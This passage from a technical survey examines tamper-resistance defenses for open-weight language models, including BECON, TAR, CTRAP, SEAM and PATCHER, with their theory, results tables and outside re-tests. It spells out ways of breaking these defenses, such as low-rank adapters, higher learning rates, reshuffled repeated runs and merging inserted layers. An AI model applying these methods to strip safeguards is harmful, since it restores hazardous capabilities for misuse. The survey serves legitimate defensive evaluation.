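SpecDef also worked on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but only when the researchers modified enough layers. The defense made training destroy the model, as it did with the language models. The researchers started from a version that had mostly stopped producing nudity and tried to restore that ability by training low-rank adapters. Without protection, about 119 of roughly 200 test images contained nudity after the attack. With a multiplier of 10,000, modifying five layers reduced the number to 83, and modifying 25 reduced it to zero. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style, the attacked models with 25 or more modified layers produced only black images.

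SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so it fails the trainability condition completely. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might inflate only the directions that matter for harmful data. That approach would again depend on how different the harmful and harmless data are.

The modified model computes the same function as the original, so it keeps all the harmful knowledge. The researchers also applied SpecDef to a Llama-3-8B model without unlearning, which answered about half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly before any attack. Every run again diverged at multipliers of 2,500 and above. SpecDef protected that model from further training but removed none of its knowledge, so a developer still needs refusals or unlearning to keep users from getting harmful information by asking for it. Someone who recognizes the inserted layers can also merge them back into their neighbors,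 and Rosati and colleagues prove that a broad class of such defenses can be undone with a predictable amount of effort.

### Why a large condition number may not be enough

In the two-weight example, the attacker cares about the loss, which can fall quickly even though y takes hundreds of steps to shrink. If σ_max is 100 and σ_min is 1, so that κ is 100, and both weights start at 1, the initial loss is 50.5. One step at a learning rate of 1/σ_max brings x to zero and cuts the loss by 99%, to 0.49.

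Starting with x at zero and y at about 10 gives the same loss and condition number, but the first step lowers the loss by only 2%, and removing 99% of it takes about 230 steps. The two starting points differ in the length of the gradient, which is 100 at the first and 10 at the second.

Nguyen and colleagues identify a gap in the case for condition-number immunization. The factor (1 − 1/κ)^t that Zheng and colleagues rely on is an upper bound on the squared distance that remains after t steps. It guarantees that training is at least that fast, but the defender needs a limit on how fast training can be.

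Tran and Woo's theory of unlearning has the same problem. They prove that, for convex losses, the total excess loss over a relearning run is at most the condition number times the initial excess loss, and they designed an unlearning method to raise both factors. Their bound is 5,050 for both starting points above, but the actual totals are about 75 and 2,540.

To get a guarantee in the right direction, Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains. For κ above 2 and learning rates between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, it is

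$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}^* \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big) - c\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t-i)}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2$$

Here 𝓛* is the lowest possible loss, and c is close to the learning rate when κ is large and the rate is well above its lower limit. (The paper starts the sum at i = 1, but its proof also requires the gradient at the released weights, i = 0.) A large κ keeps the first term high for many steps. The second term subtracts the squared gradients along the attacker's path, so if they are large, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. A developer therefore needs a large condition number and small harmful gradients.

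Small gradients usually mean that training has nearly finished, but a loss can also be almost flat far from its minimum. In the bowl-shaped case, the excess loss is at most the squared gradient divided by 2σ_min. With a gradient of length 1, the excess can be as high as 0.5 if σ_min is 1, and as high as 50 if σ_min is 0.01. A model that refuses harmful requests can therefore sit on a plateau where the harmful loss barely changes in any direction.

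The guarantee is limited in practice because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent on all the data at once. It also requires small gradients at every step of the attack, but a developer can only shape the loss near the released weights. An attacker who moves far enough from those weights may reach steep slopes.

### How BECON works

BECON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues built on this theory, trains the model on a loss with four terms:

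$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cn-min}} - \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{cn-max}}$$

The first term is ordinary safety training on refusals, which keeps the model at a safe starting point. For the plateau term, the developer computes the gradient of the harmful loss, moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the loss, and measures how far the loss falls. When ρ is small, the drop is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so training the model to minimize the drop also shrinks the gradient. The plateau term gives the most weight to examples whose loss changes most.

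The last two terms replace the condition number, which takes too much compute to calculate for a language model. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient for each. These gradients are used to approximate the Hessian. The largest squared gradient norm sets a lower bound on the approximation's highest curvature, and the smallest sets an upper bound on its lowest nonzero curvature. BECON raises the first bound and lowers the second.

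This measure is crude. In the main experiments, a batch of 16 examples made four groups, so the approximation covered at most four directions out of millions. The terms also conflict to some extent, because BECON makes one group's gradient larger while flattening the loss for the whole batch. It can do both if the groups' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Nguyen and colleagues did measure the curvature directly for one adapter in a small Qwen model, and its largest value rose and its smallest fell during immunization, as intended.

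### What each part of BECON contributes

In the ablation study, a user submitted 1,000 examples to a company's fine-tuning service, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were for a harmless task. The company fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all of them. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers to malicious questions that a classifier flagged as harmful.

| Harmless task | Safety training only | With condition-number terms | With plateau term | BECON |
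|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 23.9 | 20.1 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Movie review sentiment (SST2) | 36.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 34.6 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The paper's main ablation covers only the math problems, where the condition-number terms do little alone and the combination is far better than either part. On the other two tasks, either part gives most of the benefit, and combining them adds little or nothing. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the condition-number terms alone lowered the math score from 32.1 to 8.7, and full BECON lowered it to 8.2. The evidence supports both parts, but not the claim that both are always necessary.

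Nguyen and colleagues also adapted the method of Zheng and colleagues to Llama-2-7B. The adapted method scored 27.8 on the math task, slightly worse than safety training alone, and also did worse on the other two tasks. This is consistent with the argument that a large condition number is insufficient, but the adapted method may not have produced a large condition number in a language model.

It is less clear that small gradients explain BECON's success. The attacks used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so making every gradient a thousand times smaller would hardly change the updates. In these mixed datasets, however, the small harmful gradients are combined with larger ones from the harmless examples. AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so the harmless examples would dominate the updates. If this explains BECON's success, the plateau should protect less well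 against an attacker who trains only on harmful data.

BECON also worked when the harmful examples came from a different dataset, PureBad-100. When these made up 10% of the examples, the score on the math task was 2.5, compared with 11.3 for safety training alone. Unlike SpecDef, BECON lets users train the model for harmless purposes. After clean fine-tuning, the immunized model was about as accurate as the original on movie reviews, more accurate on news topics and slightly less accurate on math. Its general abilities declined somewhat, and its score on ARC, a test of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%.

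### Adding BECON to unlearning

The plateau and condition-number terms work with any harmful loss, so a developer can also use them to protect unlearning against fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues applied them to Zephyr-7B together with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten relative to the original model. They then fine-tuned the model on samples of that text and tested it on WMDP-Bio. They measured effectiveness as one minus accuracy, so a model that guesses scores about 0.75.

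After three passes over the relearning data, effectiveness had fallen from 0.74 to 0.49 with NPO alone but was still 0.74 with BECON added. That means the model with NPO alone answered 51% of the questions correctly, while the model with BECON answered only 26%, about what it would get by guessing. When the attacker had 60 samples, effectiveness fell to 0.37 with NPO alone and 0.64 with BECON. The model with BECON was then answering 36% correctly, so the knowledge had begun to return.

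These attacks were small, with sixty samples in batches of four giving only 15 steps per pass, and the researchers used a single learning rate. The model trained with NPO alone regained so much knowledge from so few samples that most of it must still have been in the weights, and BECON's extra terms are not designed to erase it. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and its protection against harmful requests fades under longer attacks.

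## Training against a simulated attack

BECON and condition-number immunization shape the loss near the released weights, but a determined attacker soon moves away from them. A developer can look further ahead by simulating the attack. It copies the model, runs a short harmful fine-tuning on the copy, and then updates the original so that the same attack would leave the attacker with a worse model. Repeating this many times amounts to solving

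$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta_K)$$

Here θ_K denotes the weights after K steps of harmful fine-tuning starting from θ. The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. The penalty R is low when the attacked copy is little use to an attacker, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the developer's updates the outer loop.

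### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues wanted to make harmful fine-tuning require so much data or computing power that an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch. Their experiment covered only the data requirement.

The researchers used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but not at identifying their gender, a task that stood in for harmful profiling. The researchers replaced gendered pronouns with neutral ones because, with the original pronouns, even a randomly initialized network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Pretraining therefore gave the attacker hardly any advantage for the defense to remove.

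The inner loop trained a copy of the model for up to 16 steps to predict gender. The outer loop then changed the original to raise the copy's loss on gender while keeping the loss on professions low. A high loss could mean only that the copy had swapped the two labels, like the yes-or-no model that always preferred the wrong answer, so the researchers fitted a correction to the copy's outputs before measuring its loss. With this correction, swapping the labels no longer raised the loss.

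For the real attack, they searched over 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 steps each. At every dataset size they tried, the immunized model learned to predict gender only about as well as a randomly initialized network. A version without the inner loop penalized only what the original weights revealed, and it gave no protection after fine-tuning.

Henderson and colleagues describe their method both as eliminating useful information and as leaving the model at a point where harmful training gets stuck in a poor optimum. Their result, that the model learns like a randomly initialized one, fits either description, because a model that had lost the information would also learn that way. They concede that an attacker could get the model unstuck by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

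### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called TAR. They first applied ordinary unlearning, which pushed the model's activations on hazardous text toward fixed random vectors. Then they ran 750 outer steps, each of which worked roughly as follows:

1. Choose one of six simulated attacks, which differ in data and learning rate, and run it on a copy for 64 steps.
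2. At regular points along the run, measure the penalty on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and add up the gradients.
3. Compute a second gradient that preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text.
4. Apply both gradients to the original weights and discard the copy.

Because the penalty covers several points along the run, one 64-step attack also serves as a set of shorter ones.

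The second step needs an approximation. The developer wants to know how changing the original weights would change the penalty at the end of the attack. For plain gradient descent, the exact answer is

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta_K) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla R(\theta_K)$$

where H_t is the Hessian of the harmful loss at step t. Computing this for 8 billion weights is impractical, so TAR drops all the factors in parentheses. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. In a direction where η times the curvature stays at 0.01, the dropped factors would have multiplied the gradient by 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, so TAR's version is almost twice too large there. The approximation also treats the attacker's total movement as fixed. It therefore ignores how a different starting point would change the attacker's path, which is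 what the curvature methods try to control.

### Why TAR maximizes entropy

Henderson and colleagues used the negative of the attacker's loss as their penalty. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, the attacker's loss exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones, so the attacker quickly recovered from a terrible starting point.

TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the copy's next-token predictions. Entropy is highest when the copy assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, which makes the loss on any text ln 128,256, or about 11.8 per token. Once entropy reaches this maximum at the early steps of the simulated attack, training can improve the penalty only by raising entropy at later steps. By the end of immunization, entropy was high throughout the simulated attack.

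### TAR's first results

The researchers attacked the models for 500 steps in 26 ways for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The table gives the average accuracy on the three parts of WMDP, along with general knowledge before the attack, measured by the unrelated parts of MMLU.

| Subject | Defense | General knowledge | Hazardous, before attack | Hazardous, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
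| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On average, TAR was far more resistant than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 8 to 13 points. Its resistance also varied widely between attacks. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% or below, while the other eight brought it to between 43% and 68%. The most effective attack used low-rank adapters, which none of the simulated attacks had used, and nearly restored the original score. At a threshold of 60%, TAR's recovery time in biology was therefore less than 500 steps.

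That attack used fewer than 8,000 passages about cell biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had withstood fine-tuning on far more text, so most of the knowledge that TAR suppressed was probably still in the weights.

The choice of simulated attacks strongly affected the results. When the researchers added an attack to training that combined harmless and hazardous text, accuracy after longer attacks of a similar kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. After outside retests showed that TAR's results varied with the order of the attacker's data, the researchers corrected a software error that had made their tests reuse the data orders from training. In the corrected runs, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five orders, then varied widely.

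TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the original model. Before the attacks, they succeeded twice as often on the TAR model as on the original. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology model on economics raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two.

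### Booster, with a single simulated step

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. Like BECON's plateau term, this flattens the harmful loss around the released weights but provides no direct information about the loss further away.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

When TAR kept an attacked model's hazardous knowledge low, the model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem, although it could also hurt an ordinary user whose data happened to include hazardous material. Other researchers cause this damage deliberately. They let harmful training proceed but make it reduce the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

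Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that unlearning selected knowledge cannot stop an attacker, because the model can use its general ability to learn the harmful task again. In their tests, models immunized with RepNoise or NPO became about as harmful as an unprotected one after 400 steps. CTRAP therefore takes one simulated harmful step and trains the resulting copy to predict the word "error" at every position in ordinary dialogue:

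$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p\big(\text{error} \mid \text{context};\ \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)\right]$$

The released model writes normally, but moving its weights a short way in the harmful direction makes it produce gibberish. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Gemma-2-9B after attacks with increasing numbers of harmful examples.

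| Defense | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

Each attack made 20 passes over its examples in batches of ten, so 100 examples took 200 steps and 500 took 1,000. Booster had stopped helping by 300 examples. CTRAP held up much better, though its score was rising by the end.

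CTRAP was designed for fine-tuning services, where the provider sets the learning rate, and all these attacks used the same rate. An attacker with the weights could choose a different one. The trap is sensitive to the size α of the simulated step. In a separate test, the share of harmful answers was 2.2% with α at 0.1, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tie the two kinds of training together without simulating an attack. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. If g_h and g_b are the harmful and harmless gradients, then one small harmful step changes the harmless loss to

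$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_h$$

When the dot product is negative, a small step down the harmful gradient raises the harmless loss. But unless the gradients are exactly opposite, steps in some other directions lower both losses. Changing the angle between the gradients requires second derivatives, which SEAM estimates by comparing gradients at nearby points. SEAM also trains the model on refusals and, like RepNoise, raises the harmful loss at every layer, so that an attack needs more steps and damages the model more.

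Wang and colleagues immunized Llama-2-7B against seven categories of harm, then attacked it by fine-tuning on the other categories for 250 steps. At the highest learning rate, the model's average score on general tests fell from 50.9% to 26.6% and its harmfulness score was zero. At the lowest, the general score was 49.7% and harmfulness reached 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the unprotected model. They count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% and the general score exceeds 30%, so the attack at the lowest learning rate narrowly succeeded.

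Mixing harmless examples into the attacker's data prevented the collapse. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the general score stayed at 50.8%. Harmfulness still reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without SEAM, so in this case the protection presumably came from the refusal training and the raised harmful loss. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood the few attacks they tried that also trained on harmless tasks, but they leave attacks designed to preserve general ability to future work.

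*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third method, which uses only ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers train the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text. For example, it might answer a request for help with bullying by giving a biography of J.K. Rowling. An attacker has to make these well-written answers less likely, and the researchers expect this to damage the model's ability to write good answers in general.

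The paper doesn't give enough support for that expectation. A model could stop answering questions about weapons with a coffee recipe and still give the recipe to someone who wants coffee. After an attack, the immunized Llama-2-7B-chat's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, but the paper gives no score for the unprotected model after the same attack, so it isn't clear how much of the drop SDD caused. SDD's effect on harmfulness is clearer. After training on 100 harmful examples, the unprotected model gave answers with the highest harm rating 80% of the time, and the SDD model never did.

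### Trapping training in a poor minimum

*Self-Destructing Models* had already described harmful training getting stuck. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) makes this the explicit objective. Its method simulates several steps of an attack and limits the fall in harmful loss to what the local geometry would predict, so that the attack should settle in a minimum where the harmful loss is still high. In tests on several pretrained models, it made the models more resistant to harmful training than methods that control only the curvature did.

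The proposal creates a minimum instead of searching for one, which may address Rosati and colleagues' objection that poor minima are rare. But an attacker may still be able to escape the minimum by adding noise or restarting from slightly different weights.

### What attacker each method assumes

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses into four templates by what their training objectives protect. One group trains the model to stay safe under any small change. Vaccine, for example, trains refusals while perturbing the model's activations.

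| Template | Examples | What the objective covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | Vaccine | Changes to weights or activations up to a fixed size |
| Information removal | RepNoise | The harmful representations that exist at release |
| Simulated attack | Self-destructing models, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The weights that a short attack reaches |
| Coupling | SEAM, SDD | The link between harmful and general ability at release |

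Zloczower and colleagues argue that every template assumes a limited attacker and that nothing enforces the protection after release. All 72 of their longer attacks on immunized models made the model more harmful, but they didn't test any methods that remove information.

Removal fits this argument less well than the other three templates do. RepNoise belongs in the table because it changes the activations on a particular set of harmful texts, and training can build new activations. Data filtering and gradient masking, which are not among the fifteen defenses, assume that the attacker lacks the missing knowledge or the data to teach it. They make no assumption about how many steps the attacker takes or how far the weights move.

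### Why K simulated steps do not protect against the next one

The penalty in a simulated attack depends only on the loss at the weights the attack visits. Two models with identical losses at those points would receive the same penalty, even if their losses differed greatly beyond them.

Suppose an attacker trains a single weight that starts at zero, with a learning rate of 1. The harmful loss starts at 5 and falls with a slope of only 0.01 until the weight reaches 0.65, then with a slope of 2. In a 64-step simulation, the loss goes from 5 to 4.99, which looks like an almost perfect defense. If the attacker keeps training, the loss drops to about 1 at step 66.

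A limit on curvature rules out such a sudden change, but the gradient can still grow large over many steps. If the curvature along the path never exceeds M, each step can multiply the gradient's norm by at most 1 + ηM. With ηM at 0.1, the norm could grow 2.6-fold in ten steps and almost 14,000-fold in a hundred.

In practice, protection can last well past the simulated attack. In one case, training against 16 simulated steps held off attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, and the result comes from experiments on particular models and attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps, longer simulations kept the attacker's loss high for longer. But the defender has to choose the simulation's length before release, and a real attacker can decide how long to train after that.

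*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) tested existing methods against attackers who departed from the simulation in other ways, for instance by using independently collected harmful data. In some cases the immunized model relearned the harmful ability at least as fast as the original model.

### Longer simulated attacks

An obvious reply is to simulate longer attacks. TAR starts a new attack for every outer step, so the cost rises quickly with the length. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the original on safe answers both with and without that change:

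$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

PATCHER then runs a new attack and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in total. This takes 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would take 4.5 million. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as plain safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defense ran in parallel.

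The paper justifies longer simulations with a bound on σ, the relative error in the developer's approximate gradient:

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, M₋ and M₊ are upper bounds on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G is an upper bound on the ratio of their gradients. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two lengths match, but the first term still grows with the length of the real attack. The guarantee that a small update helps holds only while σ is below 1, so it ends after about 1/(ηM₋) steps even when the simulated attack is as long as the real one.

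In the main test, the researchers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps with 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems, training all the weights. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the PATCHER model gave fully harmful answers 18.2% of the time. The figure was 56.0% after plain safety training, 57.4% with Booster and 91.2% with TAR. PATCHER held up against an attack almost seven times as long as the ones it trained on. But the harmful examples in this attack came from BeaverTails, which had also supplied the simulated attacks. When the attack used harmful examples from a different dataset, Toxic-DPO, PATCHER's figure was 71.4%, not much better than the 76.1% for plain safety training.

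Simulating 50 steps of an attack gave little protection and simulating 300 gave much more, but further increases added less. The paper suggests this is because the simulated and real attacks, when they use different data, diverge more the longer they run.

In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the dependence on length by making harmful training contractive, which means that each step brings nearby sets of weights closer together. If every step shrinks these distances to 90% of what they were, the attacker's weights cannot travel more than ten times the length of the first step, however long training continues. For plain gradient descent, this requires a loss that curves upward in every direction, as it does around a minimum, and a learning rate low enough not to overshoot. The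 guarantee therefore depends on the attacker's loss, optimizer and learning rate, and it ends if the attacker's weights leave the region where the contraction holds.

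## Both strategies measured under longer training

A defense's developers usually run the first attacks on it and decide when each one stops. A real attacker can train for longer, raise the learning rate, or run the attack several times and keep the best result. Researchers have since tried all three on both kinds of defense. Several of their tests measure harm during training, and the resulting curves are easy to misread.

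### How to read a curve of harm against steps

The horizontal axis shows how long the attacker has trained, and the vertical axis shows the model's harmful score. An undefended model's curve rises quickly and then levels off.

Suppose an undefended model passes the threshold at step 100, and a defense delays recovery by making it take ten times as long. The defended model's curve stays low for hundreds of steps, passes the threshold at step 1,000, and ends as high as the undefended model's.

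A flat curve shows only that recovery takes longer than the test. Strong resistance would produce a plateau, a curve that stays low however long the attacker trains, but stopping the attack in the example at step 500 would also produce a flat line. Zloczower and colleagues cite a check from research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), which is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack gets any further. Longer tests are realistic because most realistic attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

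In a collapse, the harmful score stays low, or rises and then falls, because the attack has ruined the model. This can look just like a plateau on the harm curve alone, so telling them apart requires a second curve that tracks the model's general ability during the same attack.

If a method has really removed the information, the score on held-out facts should stay at the guessing level as fine-tuning continues. The score on facts in the attacker's data should rise about as slowly as it would for a model learning the subject for the first time.

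The start of a curve can also be misleading. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps, so even an undefended model changes slowly at first. They point out that an attacker planning a shorter run could raise it faster.

### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024. They reran published attacks on the immunized models released by the RepNoise and TAR developers.

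For RepNoise, they kept the original code and settings but shuffled the attacker's data, which the code had always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, where the original paper reported that the defense held, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. When they switched to a widely used training library, the attack succeeded more consistently.

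An attacker needs only one success. If each run has a one-in-five chance of breaking a defense, the probability that at least one of five runs will break it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and for ten runs it is 89%. An average over runs hides this, because one complete success and four failures can average to a low score.

How much harmful training a model withstands also depends on the random seed used to immunize it. In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues report that a model immunized with seed 17 withstood three passes over the attacker's data, while a model immunized with seed 7 failed after one pass at the same learning rate. A developer could immunize several models with different seeds and release the strongest, but would have to choose it without knowing which attacks it will face.

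The results for TAR were similar. Qi and colleagues repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before immunization.

They also found that some of the attacks on TAR had failed because training was unstable at the start. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up, probably because such large updates damaged the model. Some of TAR's apparent plateaus may therefore have been early collapses. When the attacker's learning rate started lower and rose more gradually, the loss fell smoothly and the attack regularly restored most of the lost accuracy. TAR's protection thus seems to have depended partly on unstable training, as SpecDef's does by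 design.

Neither defense had removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on text its developers had wanted it to retain restored most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. An earlier version of the TAR model showed some of this knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% in the standard test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its full answers. The updated version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

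Averaging over attacks can be as misleading as averaging over runs. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged its results over 28 attacks. Twenty of the biology attacks were variants of one method on one dataset, and only two of the 28 used low-rank adapters, which broke the defense. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defense is meant to withstand, as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, is certified to hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools, which is a form of weak resistance.

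### Trading steps for a higher learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues tested many defenses against the same attack at five learning rates. The table shows some of their results as the average number of steps, over three runs, until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%. Where the attack had not succeeded by step 510, the table gives the final accuracy instead.

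| Model | Accuracy before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.000008 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defense | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% at 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% at 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% at 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% at 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
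| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | – | – | – | 47.6% at 510 | 126 |

The filtered model comes from *Deep Ignorance* and is not a Llama model, so its row needs separate treatment. The others are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

TAR's protection depended on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, the TAR model still performed close to chance after 510 steps, while the undefended model had passed the threshold at step 93. At five times that rate, the TAR model passed the threshold in 126 steps.

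The flat result at the lowest rate may come from stopping too early. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient, so the number of steps times the learning rate is a rough limit on how far a weight can move. For TAR, this product is close to 0.0006 at each of the three middle rates. At the lowest rate, reaching 0.0006 would take about 600 steps, but the test ended at 510. The rule is only approximate, since it would predict 200 to 300 steps for RepNoise at the lowest rate, but that model had reached only 46.8% after 510.

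A defense's recovery time is the number of steps the fastest attack on it takes. The fastest attack took 10 steps on the undefended model, 23 on RMU, 30 on RepNoise, 50 on gradient difference and 66 on TAR. Compared with the undefended model, the fastest attack took less than seven times as long on TAR and only about three times as long on RepNoise. Small differences mean little, since the researchers seem to have tested the models only every ten steps.

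Here too, the runs varied in ways the averages don't show. For gradient difference at a rate of 0.000005, the three runs averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, which is only possible if two succeeded after about 80 steps and the third was still unfinished at 510. An attacker would keep one of the two fast runs.

RMU, gradient difference and RepNoise all aim to remove information from a finished model, and they lasted no longer than TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. The held-out facts test had already shown that the three removal methods leave most of the knowledge in the weights, so the table compares ways of hiding knowledge and is weak evidence about removal as a strategy.

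### Many passes over the same harmful data

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well BECON resists an attacker who keeps reusing the same harmful examples. They trained low-rank adapters on Llama-2-7B models using only harmful data from BeaverTails, then measured the percentage of malicious questions that received a harmful answer. None of the attack examples appeared in the immunization data or the final test.

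| Defense | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 75 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON clearly delayed the attack. After five passes the model was almost harmless, and after 50 it gave harmful answers about half the time. BECON was far ahead of TAR after ten passes, but after 100 the two were less than three points apart. The paper gives no scores for an undefended model under this attack, so it is unclear whether the small differences at the end reflect any remaining protection.

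RepNoise's apparent stability between 5 and 20 passes was mostly luck. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass test with two other random seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9 instead of 15.7. BECON scored between 24.6 and 27.5 on all three seeds. BECON did better on average, and its results were much more reliable.

A higher learning rate had much the same effect as more passes. The table below compares the five-pass attack with one ten times as long and one with ten times the learning rate.

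| Defense | 5 passes | 50 passes | 5 passes, 10 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 50.2 | 47.9 |

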